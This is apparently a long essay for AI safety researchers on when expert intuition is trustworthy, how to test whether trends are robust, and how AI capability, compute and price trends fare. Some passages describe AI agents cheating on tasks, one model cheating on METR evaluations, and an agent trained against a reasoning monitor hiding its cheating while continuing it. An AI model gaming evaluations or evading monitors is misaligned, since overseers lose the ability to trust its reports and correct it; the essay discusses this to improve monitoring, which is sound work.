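Experience can also make a person's judgment worse. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, describe a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He examined patients' tongues with his fingers and spread the disease from one patient to the next, so his predictions always came true.

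Hogarth and colleagues compare the setting in which people learn with the one in which they use what they learned. They call a learning environment kind if the two match, apart from random error, and wicked if the settings differ systematically, for example because people don't see some failures, the kinds of cases change, or their own actions affect the results.

The head of a research group can easily end up like the typhoid doctor. Suppose half of all proposed projects would succeed with equal support, and she cannot tell which. She gives her favourites the best students and the most computing time, which raises their success rate to 70%, while the rate for the rest drops to 30%. After ten years, she has an impressive record of picking successful projects, but only because she gave her picks more support.

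Hogarth and colleagues also describe the hot stove effect, in which people avoid anything that once turned out badly and so never find out if it has improved. A researcher who got useless results in 2023 when using AI to check code written by other AIs might still be telling students not to bother, even though those results came from a model that nobody uses any more.

A changing environment is usually wicked, but people can learn from it if they can work out how it changes, as they do with the seasons. A researcher who has repeated the same experiment on five generations of models may have a good sense of what the sixth will do, which they would not get from spending the same years on one model.

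### Reading the present well

Much of the conflict between the two literatures disappears if the fast executives were good at judging current conditions. Weekly figures on orders and cash gave them regular cues and quick feedback about their own firms, which are the conditions Kahneman and Klein set for trusting intuition. Nothing in the study suggests that they could predict the computer industry five years ahead.

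Eisenhardt found that the chief executives who used the most current information were also the ones whose colleagues most often called them intuitive, and she suggested that constant attention to the figures might have trained their intuition. The one described most strongly as intuitive was the least experienced in the study. Her data on this point were limited, but they fit the idea that recent practice counts for more than years in the job. She later wrote in *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, about teams that build "collective intuition" through frequent meetings and up-to-date measurements.

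Klein's firefighters needed only one option, but the executives compared several and kept one in reserve. This is a sensible precaution for people who can't fully trust their first idea. A fire commander has seen hundreds of similar fires, while a firm may choose a new strategy only once in several years.

Khatri and Ng's result is harder to explain, since an unstable industry should offer fewer reliable cues. Instability may hurt formal analysis even more than it hurts intuition. Suppose managers in a stable industry make the right choice 80% of the time by analysis and 70% by intuition, but only 50% and 55% of the time in an unstable one. Intuition would then be the better method in the unstable industry, even though it would be less reliable there than in the stable one and barely better than guessing. A person who saw only that intuitive managers did better in the unstable industry might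 wrongly conclude that instability sharpens intuition.

### Four tasks in safety research

Kahneman and Klein point out that professionals are often expert at only some parts of their job. Auditors may be good at checking accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A safety researcher's tasks also differ greatly in how much chance they offer to learn. The figures below are rough guesses.

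| Task | Time until the result | Chances to learn in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging an experiment | Minutes to days | Thousands |
| Choosing the next experiment | Days to weeks | A few hundred |
| Picking an agenda | Years | One or two |
| Judging a threat years away | Years, or never | None |

Debugging is the research task most like firefighting. If a model suddenly scores 100% on a test, an experienced researcher suspects that the answers leaked into its training data, and she can check within the hour. Such mistakes recur across generations of models, so her instincts about them should stay useful.

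She gets slower and less clear feedback when she chooses the next experiment. A disappointing result may be due to a bad idea or a bug in the code, and she never sees the result of the experiment she turned down. Her instincts here still deserve some trust, particularly about models she has worked with recently.

Researchers get almost no practice at choosing an agenda. Early feedback comes mostly from citations, grants and conference acceptances, which measure what colleagues think, and colleagues who share a researcher's mistake will confirm it. By the time anyone knows whether the agenda helped, the models will have changed. A strong feeling about which agenda is best therefore shouldn't count for much on its own. Explicitly comparing how each would fare under different arrival dates for advanced AI is safer.

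Nobody has practised judging threats such as an AI takeover and learned from the results. One researcher may feel that a takeover is obviously coming and another that the idea is absurd, but neither feeling comes from the kind of experience that makes intuition reliable. Researchers can still use their knowledge to break the threat into parts, some of which they can test now. For example, they could measure how often a monitor catches sabotage that they have planted.

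Even finding out whether someone is good at picking agendas would take a very long time. Suppose a researcher picks the better of two options 60% of the time. To show that she does better than chance, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting her skill, she needs about 150 choices with known outcomes. She would reach that number in six working weeks if she made five debugging decisions a day, in about three years if she chose one experiment a week, and in 600 years if she picked a new agenda every four years.

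The main danger is that an expert carries confidence from one task to another. If her hunches about broken code are nearly always right, she will probably feel just as sure of her hunches about research agendas, and students will be inclined to believe her.

### Tests of research judgement

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether people can tell which research idea will work. They gave experts descriptions of two ideas from a published paper, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. The 25 experts worked on language models, and most had published on the topic they were judging. Each of the 45 pairs went to five experts, who each spent about nine minutes on it.

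The experts' majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but that figure is inflated because those experts were chosen using the test results. An AI system that Wen and colleagues trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right on 64.4%.

The test of 45 pairs is small. A person who guessed would usually get between 16 and 29 right, and the system got 29. The full set of 1,585 pairs gives stronger evidence. The system got 77% of those right, while the same model without the training got about 52%.

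So in Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment was regular enough to learn from, but the experts hadn't had enough practice. Hardly any researcher has judged thousands of pairs of ideas and been told each time which one worked better. Wen and colleagues also found that complicated mathematics in an idea that didn't work often misled the experts, while the system handled these cases better. Lessons in this field may go out of date quickly. The same training raised the accuracy of an older model, whose knowledge ended in 2021, only from 45% to about 54%, although that model was also weaker.

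The test is a limited measure of research judgement. Both ideas in each pair came from published work, so the test left out the many ideas that people abandoned. Nine minutes is also much less than a researcher would spend before committing a month to a project, and a high benchmark score doesn't show that an idea will make AI safer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training much smaller models for a similar task, so such predictors may soon be cheap enough for any research group to use.

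Agreement among experts can hide a lack of skill. Wen and colleagues' experts agreed with the majority on their pair 75% of the time on average, but each expert's own vote counted towards that majority. If five people toss coins, each has an 11/16 (about 69%) chance of agreeing with the majority, because only two of the other four tosses need to match theirs.

This matters for *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark about AI safety research. Experienced researchers were shown 92 pairs of safety research proposals and said which of each pair they preferred. They discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

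These results show that models don't share the researchers' taste, but nobody knows whether that taste is good, because no one has carried out both proposals in each pair and compared the results. Selecting for strong confidence is also a poor way to select for accuracy, as Kahneman found when he assessed officer candidates. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal. A student choosing between two projects can therefore use the researchers' agreement to predict which one other researchers will welcome, but needs other evidence to judge which one will work.

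AI does much better where an experiment supplies the answer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 experts eight open-ended research tasks. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent wrote everyone's code. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

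AI can thus learn to choose the next experiment, and on these tasks it already chooses better than people do. The results are much weaker evidence that AI can choose a research agenda, because a model gets its feedback within the task. A researcher might reasonably let AI propose the next ten experiments and still choose the overall problem herself, though she has no proof that she chooses problems well.

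### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI.

These programmers had years of practice on the same projects and had just done the work themselves. But none of them had done the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two and correct their impression. Working with AI may also have felt easier, which people can mistake for working faster.

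METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that newer tools were speeding programmers up rather than slowing them down, although by then many were unwilling to do some tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. By November, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration at Anthropic. The programmers' error is still a reason for caution about users' estimates of AI's effect, which some timeline models rely on.

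### Supplying the missing feedback

Researchers can create some of the feedback that their work doesn't provide. The easiest way is to write down a prediction with a probability before each experiment and check it afterwards. A researcher might write, "70% that the monitor catches at least half of the planted errors." This takes a minute, and it stops her from deciding later that she had expected the result.

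A researcher should track her accuracy separately for each kind of judgement. Suppose she is 80% confident both in her diagnoses of bugs and in her predictions about whether a method will work on the next model, but the diagnoses are right 80% of the time and the predictions only 55%. She can keep trusting her hunches about bugs, but she should test new methods on the next model early, before she has spent six months on them.

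Scoring a researcher's predictions separately for each generation of models can show when her intuition has gone out of date. If her average Brier score is 0.15 on last year's models and 0.27 on this year's, she would now do better by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. With only ten predictions the difference could easily be luck, but with a hundred she should take it seriously.

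A researcher who tests her predictions only on the experiments she chose won't learn whether she rejected good ones. Her group could set aside a small part of its budget for ideas its members ranked low, choose among them by lottery, and give them the same support as the favourites. This takes a lot of resources for large projects but few for experiments that last a day. The group could also rerun its old failures on each new generation of models, to avoid the hot stove effect, in which an early failure stops people from retrying something that might now work. To measure whether AI saves time, researchers can randomly decide before each task whether to allow it, as METR did, and time the work.

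Practice on old cases might help too. Hogarth and colleagues report that after experiencing many simulated outcomes, people judged probabilities quite accurately on problems that people typically get wrong. A doctoral student could practice on past research by guessing which of two ideas did better and then looking up the answer. At nine minutes a pair, 300 pairs would take 45 hours. Nobody has shown that this makes people better at choosing research. Wen and colleagues' system learned from much the same exercise, but it needed far more examples.

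None of these methods produces enough feedback to train anyone's intuition about agendas. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem for large plans of that kind. Team members imagine that their project has failed disastrously, and each spends two minutes writing down why. They then read out their reasons, starting with the leader, which makes it easier for junior members to admit doubts. A team that names "the next models stopped writing down their reasoning" as a cause of failure can start testing for it that week.

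## How to test whether a dynamic is robust

Nobody gets enough feedback to judge by feel which research agenda will still matter in five years, so a researcher who bases a project on a dynamic she expects to last needs other ways to check it. She can ask whether the dynamic has survived earlier upheavals, whether independent evidence supports it, and whether it has a known cause that someone has reason to sustain. She can also ask whether it will hold once people act on it, and whether it predicts data other than the data used to identify it. Each of these tests can mislead, so she should use several.

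### Survival through earlier changes

A trend that has lasted through several changes of method or hardware probably doesn't depend on any one of them. The cost of computing kept falling as engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and then to chips. In 1975, this history was a good reason to expect further falls even if something else replaced chips, whereas improvements in vacuum tubes alone would not have been.

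The number of changes the data cover matters more than the number of measurements. Ten years of monthly data on AI models that all share one design give little idea of what would happen under another design.

Suppose a durable trend has a 95% chance of surviving each such change and a fragile one has a 50% chance. If someone thinks a trend is equally likely to be either and then learns that it has survived three changes, she should put the probability that it is durable at about 87%. But that estimate is too high if she noticed the trend only because it had survived. Among eight fragile trends, there is a 66% chance that at least one survives three changes by luck, and people will write about those that survive.

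Studies of technology can also leave out cases that don't fit the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. They studied the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement and dropped the other 13, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had generally risen by a factor of two or three. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but an estimate of how often technologies improve would need to include all 66.

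People can also make a trend appear to continue by changing what it refers to. Gordon Moore's observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but others have since used his name for trends in speed and cost. A researcher should specify the quantity before counting how many changes the trend has lasted through.

### Support from independent sources

The population biologist Richard Levins wanted to draw true conclusions from models he knew were false in detail. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he recommended studying a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways but share one biological assumption. If the models all give similar results, those results probably don't depend on the simplifications.

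One of his examples was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He got this result from a model with two habitats, a model with a continuous range of environments, and a model that included a simple account of inheritance.

The philosopher William Wimsatt turned the idea into a general method in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). Its four steps are to examine several independent ways of deriving or measuring something, look for what stays the same across them, work out how far the agreement extends and what it depends on, and explain any failures. He also gives the arithmetic behind it. If four independent arguments for a conclusion each have a 30% chance of being unsound, the chance that all four are unsound is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

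This calculation fails if the arguments share a weakness. Suppose all four also require the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false. The chance that all four are unsound is then about 21%, and a fifth argument that requires the same assumption would barely lower it.

Wimsatt describes how this happened in biology. Michael Wade surveyed 12 mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours some groups of organisms over others. Almost all predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But when Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, group selection had a strong effect and could overwhelm selection among individuals. He then found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so Wimsatt blames shared habits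 of simplification more than prejudice.

Orzack and Sober made a more basic objection in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) describes three cases in their argument: researchers might know that at least one of their models is true, know that all of them are false, or not know either way. Agreement among the models guarantees a true result only if at least one of them is true. But researchers check for agreement because all their models are simplified, and false models can agree on something false.

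Levins replied that his method had always relied on observation, because biologists use it to choose the common assumption and later to test the predictions. He saw the search for robust results as a way to learn "how much we can get away with not knowing". His 1966 article also gives an example of the error that worried his critics. Two quite different models implied that species with a higher growth rate have smaller average populations. But in both models, a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster, which nobody had intended. Levins therefore refused to treat the result as a biological fact.

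According to the Volterra principle, a poison that kills both predators and prey increases the number of prey relative to predators. In the simplest model, the average number of predators is g/a and the average number of prey is d/(ab), where g is the prey's growth rate, d is the predators' death rate, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn prey into offspring. If a pesticide lowers g from 1.0 to 0.8 and raises d from 0.5 to 0.7, the average number of predators falls by 20% and the average number of prey rises by 40%.

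Weisberg shows that the principle still holds in models that limit the prey's food supply or the predators' appetite. Other features of the simplest model, such as its endless regular cycles, disappear after a slight change. The agreement between models shows which assumptions the principle doesn't depend on, but not that any real animals fit the structure the models share. Weisberg therefore writes such results as conditionals: other things being equal, if the common structure is present, the result will follow. Researchers still have to check whether real populations have that structure.

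Agreement between measurements is usually stronger evidence than agreement between models. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, imagines weighing herself on scales from several manufacturers, all of which show 300 pounds. If she does weigh that much, her weight explains the agreement, because it acts on every scale. A fact about the future doesn't act on today's forecasting models, so it wouldn't by itself explain why they agree.

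Two common methods of forecasting a technology's cost are a general form of Moore's law, which extends the cost trend over time, and Wright's law, which links cost to the total amount that companies have produced so far. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in the vast majority of cases both methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Both rely on the same record of past costs, so an unexpected change in costs upsets both forecasts.

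The same caution applies when different methods all shift towards earlier AGI dates. Sarma and colleagues treat surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent methods, though they warn that all have serious limitations. The people who produce these forecasts follow much the same news and the same few measurements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

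Philosophers still dispute how much agreement between models can prove, but Lehtinen argues in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that a new model adds support when it drops an assumption that might have produced the earlier results. Dropping an assumption that everybody already considered irrelevant adds almost nothing. So if three studies of a safety method all used one company's AI models, a fourth study on another company's models is worth more than a larger study on the first company's.

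### A known cause and someone to keep it going

A researcher who knows why a trend continues has some idea of what would end it. Suppose AI companies have shared their safety test results with outside researchers for five years. That record alone doesn't show why they share them. If large customers demand it, the practice will probably last as long as those customers care. But if the companies share results because none has embarrassed them yet, the first bad one could end the practice.

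Many trends in technology continue only because people pay for them. Sarma and colleagues consider computing power one of the more useful inputs to AI forecasts because it follows from the economics of hardware. They regard investment as informed bets by people with something to lose. Forecasters can also use costs to estimate when a trend has to slow. Spending that starts at $1 billion a year and triples annually would reach $1 trillion in a little over six years, and few organisations could pay for a seventh year of tripling.

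A plausible cause and a strong incentive aren't enough to make a dynamic robust, though. Engineers know how to remove carbon dioxide from the air, and governments and companies want them to do it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes in 2024, and the median expert expected 600,000. The machines captured about 10,000. Experts on nuclear power in the United States had even more time to learn, but for several decades they underestimated its cost by roughly a factor of three.

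Knowing the cause isn't always necessary either. Farmer and Lafond forecast the costs of their 53 technologies without using information about why those costs were falling, and their method still estimated the size of its errors fairly well. Causes are also easy to invent afterwards. A researcher can guard against this by working out what else her explanation implies. If she thinks a monitor works because models represent deception consistently, it should also work on kinds of deception absent from its training data.

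### Regularities that fail when people act on them

Some relationships hold only until someone tries to exploit them. Economic models of the 1960s and 1970s contained a lasting trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which suggested that a government could keep unemployment low by accepting higher inflation. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such models could not support this advice, however well they forecast. People set wages and prices partly based on their expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations. The relationship would therefore change even if economists had measured it perfectly under the old policy.

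As an example with invented numbers, suppose households spend 90% of the income they expect to last, and two-thirds of the past variation in their income was lasting. An economist who compares spending with income will find that households spend about 60 cents of each extra dollar (0.9 × 2/3). The government then sends every household a single payment of $1,000 and expects each to spend $600. But the households know the money won't come again, so they spend much less.

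Lucas thought forecasters' own habits showed that the relationships in their models were drifting. They ignored data from before 1947, kept re-estimating their equations, and adjusted them after a run of errors. This improved their short-term forecasts. But when relationships drift, a model can be nearly right about the next few months and still be wrong by any amount about a policy's long-run effect. By the same reasoning, a good record of forecasting AI a year ahead doesn't show that the forecaster knows what a new law would do.

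Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a broader version of this warning. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, report that his original version was about statistical patterns, which he expected to break down once somebody tried to use them "for control purposes". They distinguish several ways this happens, each of which begins when people push a useful measure so far that improving it further does no good or does harm.

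A safety team could cause such a collapse without noticing. Suppose an AI agent cheats on 10% of its tasks, and the team flags any run whose written reasoning contains a certain phrase. The phrase appears in 90% of cheating runs and 5% of honest ones, so a flagged run has a 67% chance of involving cheating. The team then trains the agent to avoid the phrase. The agent cheats just as often, but now uses the phrase in only 10% of cheating runs and still in 5% of honest ones, so the chance that a flagged run involves cheating falls to 18%. The number of flagged runs also falls by about 60%, which might persuade managers that the training made the agent honest.

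Benchmarks are under similar pressure. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release, and that test questions have leaked into training data.

Some regularities survive intervention. The Volterra principle describes an intervention, and it holds because insects don't change their behaviour when a farmer learns about it, though they may eventually evolve resistance to the poison. Lucas also accepted that some drift, such as drift from new technology, is unrelated to people adapting to policy.

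A short trial can mislead in the other direction, because adaptation takes time. Lucas expected it to usually be slow. A monitor might work well for a month but fail after developers have spent a year choosing models that it didn't flag. Researchers can speed up this test by training a copy of a small model to evade the monitor, then checking how much the monitor still catches.

### Predicting data that nobody used to find the trend

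Finding a curve that fits past data is easy, as titotal showed by drawing six through METR's measurements. A curve that also predicts later data deserves more trust, since nobody could have adjusted it to fit that data.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only what people knew then. They used only six years of costs for each forecast and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to check. The errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as their theory predicted. Over horizons of more than 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast.

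Hindcasts make a method look more accurate than it is if the person running them uses hindsight. Farmer and Lafond chose their 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, but a forecaster halfway through couldn't have known which would keep improving. Their 6,000 forecasts also overlap heavily, since many concern the same technology in neighbouring years, and Farmer and Lafond used simulations to allow for this. Forecasts written down before the data exist avoid both problems, but building up a record of them takes years.

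### How far a trend forecast can miss

Farmer and Lafond treat progress as a random walk with drift. Every year a technology improves by the same average amount, plus or minus a random shock, and later years don't make up for the shock. They work with logarithms, so an equal amount means an equal percentage. The forecaster takes the average yearly change over the past m years and extends it for t more. The variance of the error is

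s² × (t + t²/m)

Here s is the volatility, the standard deviation of the shocks over one year. The term t comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The term t²/m comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the average rate from m years of data. That error has variance s²/m, and its effect on the forecast grows in proportion to t, so the variance of the effect grows with t².

Suppose an AI ability has doubled three times a year over a two-year record, with random shocks whose accumulated standard deviation is one doubling after a year and grows with the square root of time. The standard deviation of the forecast error is √(1 + 1/2), or about 1.2 doublings, one year ahead and √(3 + 9/2), or about 2.7 doublings, three years ahead. The forecast for year three is nine doublings, about 500 times today's level, but the range within one standard deviation runs from about 77 to 3,400 times today's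 level.

The uncertainty looks smaller when expressed as time. At three doublings a year, 2.7 doublings take about 11 months, so someone who expects the ability to cross a threshold in three years should allow roughly 11 months either way. The actual range is lopsided, because a slower rate delays the date more than an equally faster rate advances it. Nine doublings take 36 months at three a year, 27 months at four a year, and 54 months at two a year.

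A longer record helps most with distant forecasts. The table gives the standard deviation in doublings, still with a volatility of 1.

| Years ahead | Two-year record | Eight-year record | Endless record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

A longer record improves the estimate of the average rate, but measuring more often doesn't. Monthly measurements over two years give 24 small changes instead of two large ones, but the average rate still depends only on the first and last points. The extra measurements do improve the estimate of volatility, which the example treated as known. When the forecaster has to estimate volatility from n changes, the average squared error relative to that estimate is larger by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − 3). This factor is 2 for five changes and about 1.1 for 24, and the formula doesn't apply when there are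 only two yearly changes.

The average squared forecast error in Farmer and Lafond's data was about twice as large as this formula predicted, apparently because a good or bad year tended to be followed by another like it. If the same were true of the AI ability in the example, the uncertainty at three years would be 3.9 doublings, or about 15 months.

Volatility also tends to be higher for technologies that improve quickly. In Farmer and Lafond's data, it was about three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. At that ratio, something that doubles three times a year would have a volatility of 2.3 doublings instead of 1, and an uncertainty of about 25 months at three years. None of their technologies improved nearly that fast, so this figure is only a reason not to assume a small volatility based on a slower field.

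The formula treats the average rate as constant, so its most important omission is a change in the trend itself. If the rate in the example rises from 3 doublings a year to 4.5 after the first year, the ability will be three doublings above the forecast by year three, which is more than one standard deviation. Farmer and Lafond's records include some breaks of this kind, and they found that these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is encouraging, but the records cover 53 technologies, most of them chemicals, and don't show how often trends in AI break.

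The possibility of a break makes it hard to decide how much of the record to use. More years give a better estimate of a constant rate, but if the rate has changed, they mix the old rate with the new. Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors kept shrinking as they used more data, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail, much as the errors would if rates were constant. A researcher studying a younger field could forecast from both a short and a long record, and treat any difference as further uncertainty.

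The formula also shows that one more year of data can prove little. In the example, the forecast for next year is three doublings, and the range within two standard deviations runs from about half a doubling to five and a half. Both a near halt and a near doubling of the pace would be compatible with the old trend. Anyone who promises to abandon a two-year-old trend if the data contradict it should first check whether one more year of data could contradict it.

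### Direction, rate and consequence

The direction of a regularity can be robust even if its rate is not, and people often use the evidence for one to support the other. Under the model in the example above, there is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that the ability will be lower in three years than it is today, but only an even chance that it will have doubled at least nine times. Levins preferred to predict inequalities, such as "more in this environment than in that one", because they could stay true when the exact numbers were wrong.

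In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the forecasts also all moved earlier, but by very different amounts depending on the milestone. In one year, the median date moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform people at every task and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour.

The consequences of a trend need separate evidence. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, so a fall in price was fairly safe to predict. But cheap panels don't guarantee cheap electricity, because the rest of a solar installation had not become cheaper as quickly. If panels are half the cost of an installation and their price falls by 90%, the whole installation becomes only 45% cheaper.

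If the amount of AI-written code doubles every year, the number of dangerous flaws may not grow at all, because each year's models might make half as many per thousand lines. People building tools to check AI-written code may need to know only that the amount of code will grow. A decision about when those tools must be ready depends on how fast it will grow, and a claim that they will prevent disasters depends on the effects of that growth, such as how many dangerous flaws it produces.

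### A one-page record

A researcher can put all of this on one page before she commits to a project.

1. Write the dynamic as a conditional, in Weisberg's form, and name the quantity that somebody will measure.
2. State the direction, the rate with a range, and the consequence separately, and underline the ones that the project needs.
3. List the changes that the dynamic has survived, along with similar regularities that failed.
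4. List the evidence, and count any items that share data or a doubtful assumption as one.
5. Name the cause, who pays to keep it going, and what would make them stop.
6. Say who might act on the dynamic, and how it could change if they did.
7. Forecast the next measurement, with a range, before seeing it.
8. Write down the result that would count as failure, the date for checking it, and what will happen to the project. This works as a trigger.

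Here is the record for an invented project on monitors.

| Entry | What the researcher writes |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | Other things being equal, if we retrain our monitor on each new model's internal activity, it will catch about as much planted sabotage as before. |
| Direction, rate, consequence | No large decline; at most three percentage points lost per generation; fewer successful acts of sabotage. The project needs the first two. |
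| Survived | Three generations of models and one change of design. Two simpler monitors failed at the second generation. |
| Evidence | Two teams found it, but with the same set of planted acts, so this counts as one. |
| Cause and incentive | Models need to represent their plans in order to carry them out. Companies pay because they want to use agents on sensitive code. |
| If people act on it | Developers may train models against the monitor. We will do this to a small model ourselves. |
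| Forecast | 80–92% caught on the next model. |
| Failure | Below 75% on 200 planted acts, checked within a month of release. We then stop extending the monitor and look for the cause. |

The number of planted acts matters in the last entry. A monitor that catches 86% of such acts on average would almost never score below 75% on a test with 200 of them, but it would do so about 5% of the time on a test with only 20.

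## How current AI trends fare on those tests

Safety researchers already base projects on several AI trends: models complete longer tasks, computing power grows, prices fall, and AI does more of the research that improves AI. Data from late 2026 support the direction of most of these trends, but few have kept a steady rate. Claims about their consequences usually need separate evidence.

### Longer tasks

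*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found the following doubling times, in days.

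| Models released from | Old set of 170 tasks | New set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The upward trend has continued through several changes in how companies build AI, from GPT-2, which only continued a text, to models that reason before they answer and use tools, but it has sped up. The doubling time since 2024 is three to four months, about half the original figure, and part of that change depends on which tasks METR chose. Its new task set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

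The trend therefore kept its direction, but extending it still gave poor dates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour in early 2025. At the original rate, reaching 12 hours would have taken 3.6 doublings, or 25 months, so the trend pointed to spring 2027. METR published an estimate of about 12 hours in early 2026. Forecasts also depend heavily on which tasks are used to measure the horizon. Over three years, the horizon would grow about 1,000-fold at the old task set's doubling time of 109 days and 5,000-fold at the new set's 89 days.

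In early 2026 it was uncertain whether the faster rate would last. In one of the three paths in *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from that time, the doubling time slowed to seven months again by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration. However, Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, and a change of method that sped up progress once may not do so again.

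The time-horizon measurement is now failing. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to test GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these estimates reliable. The highest is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

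METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used these to test public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress remained exponential on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but that models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

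Ordinary research work seems to lie somewhere between those extremes. Naam compared benchmark-based estimates with companies' internal data on the same models, and found that the estimated 80% time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, it would delay every milestone by the same amount, about 20 months if horizons double every four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish whether it will, and METR's earlier work in other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

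A researcher can safely assume that models will complete longer checkable tasks next year than this year. This assumption justifies building monitors that can follow a week of an agent's work instead of an hour. It doesn't justify a deadline, and it gives little evidence of when AI will be able to choose a research agenda.

### Computing power and prices

Growth in AI computing power, by contrast, has slowed. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecaster who extended the 2023 rate would have expected the computing power sold each quarter to be 88 times larger by mid-2026 than at the end of 2023, but at 2.5-fold a year it was only about ten times larger.

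The cause of this trend is well known. Companies buy chips because they expect to make money from them, so growth should continue while buyers can find the money and electricity, and slow when they can't. But the growth rate depends on which quantity a forecaster tracks. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) counts all the chips sold to date and estimates how many AI agents they could run. That number grew much faster than sales did, largely because newer chips are better at running agents, and Epoch AI expects its growth to slow.

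Chip sales are also a poor guide to what AI can do. Their growth slowed at about the time progress in AI's abilities sped up. A project on tracking chips, for example to verify an international agreement, can assume there will be many more of them. But a forecast of AI's abilities needs to account for better algorithms as well as chip sales.

Those algorithms, along with better chips, have made AI much cheaper to use. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The rate for a particular score can differ greatly from this average. Getting 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

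The fall in price matters most for safety where an attacker is short of money. If the AI use for a harmful project costs $100,000 today, it will cost about $600 in two years at the average rate, or $4,000 if prices fall only fivefold a year. Far more people can afford either price, so a researcher working on misuse can plan for cheap attacks without knowing the rate.

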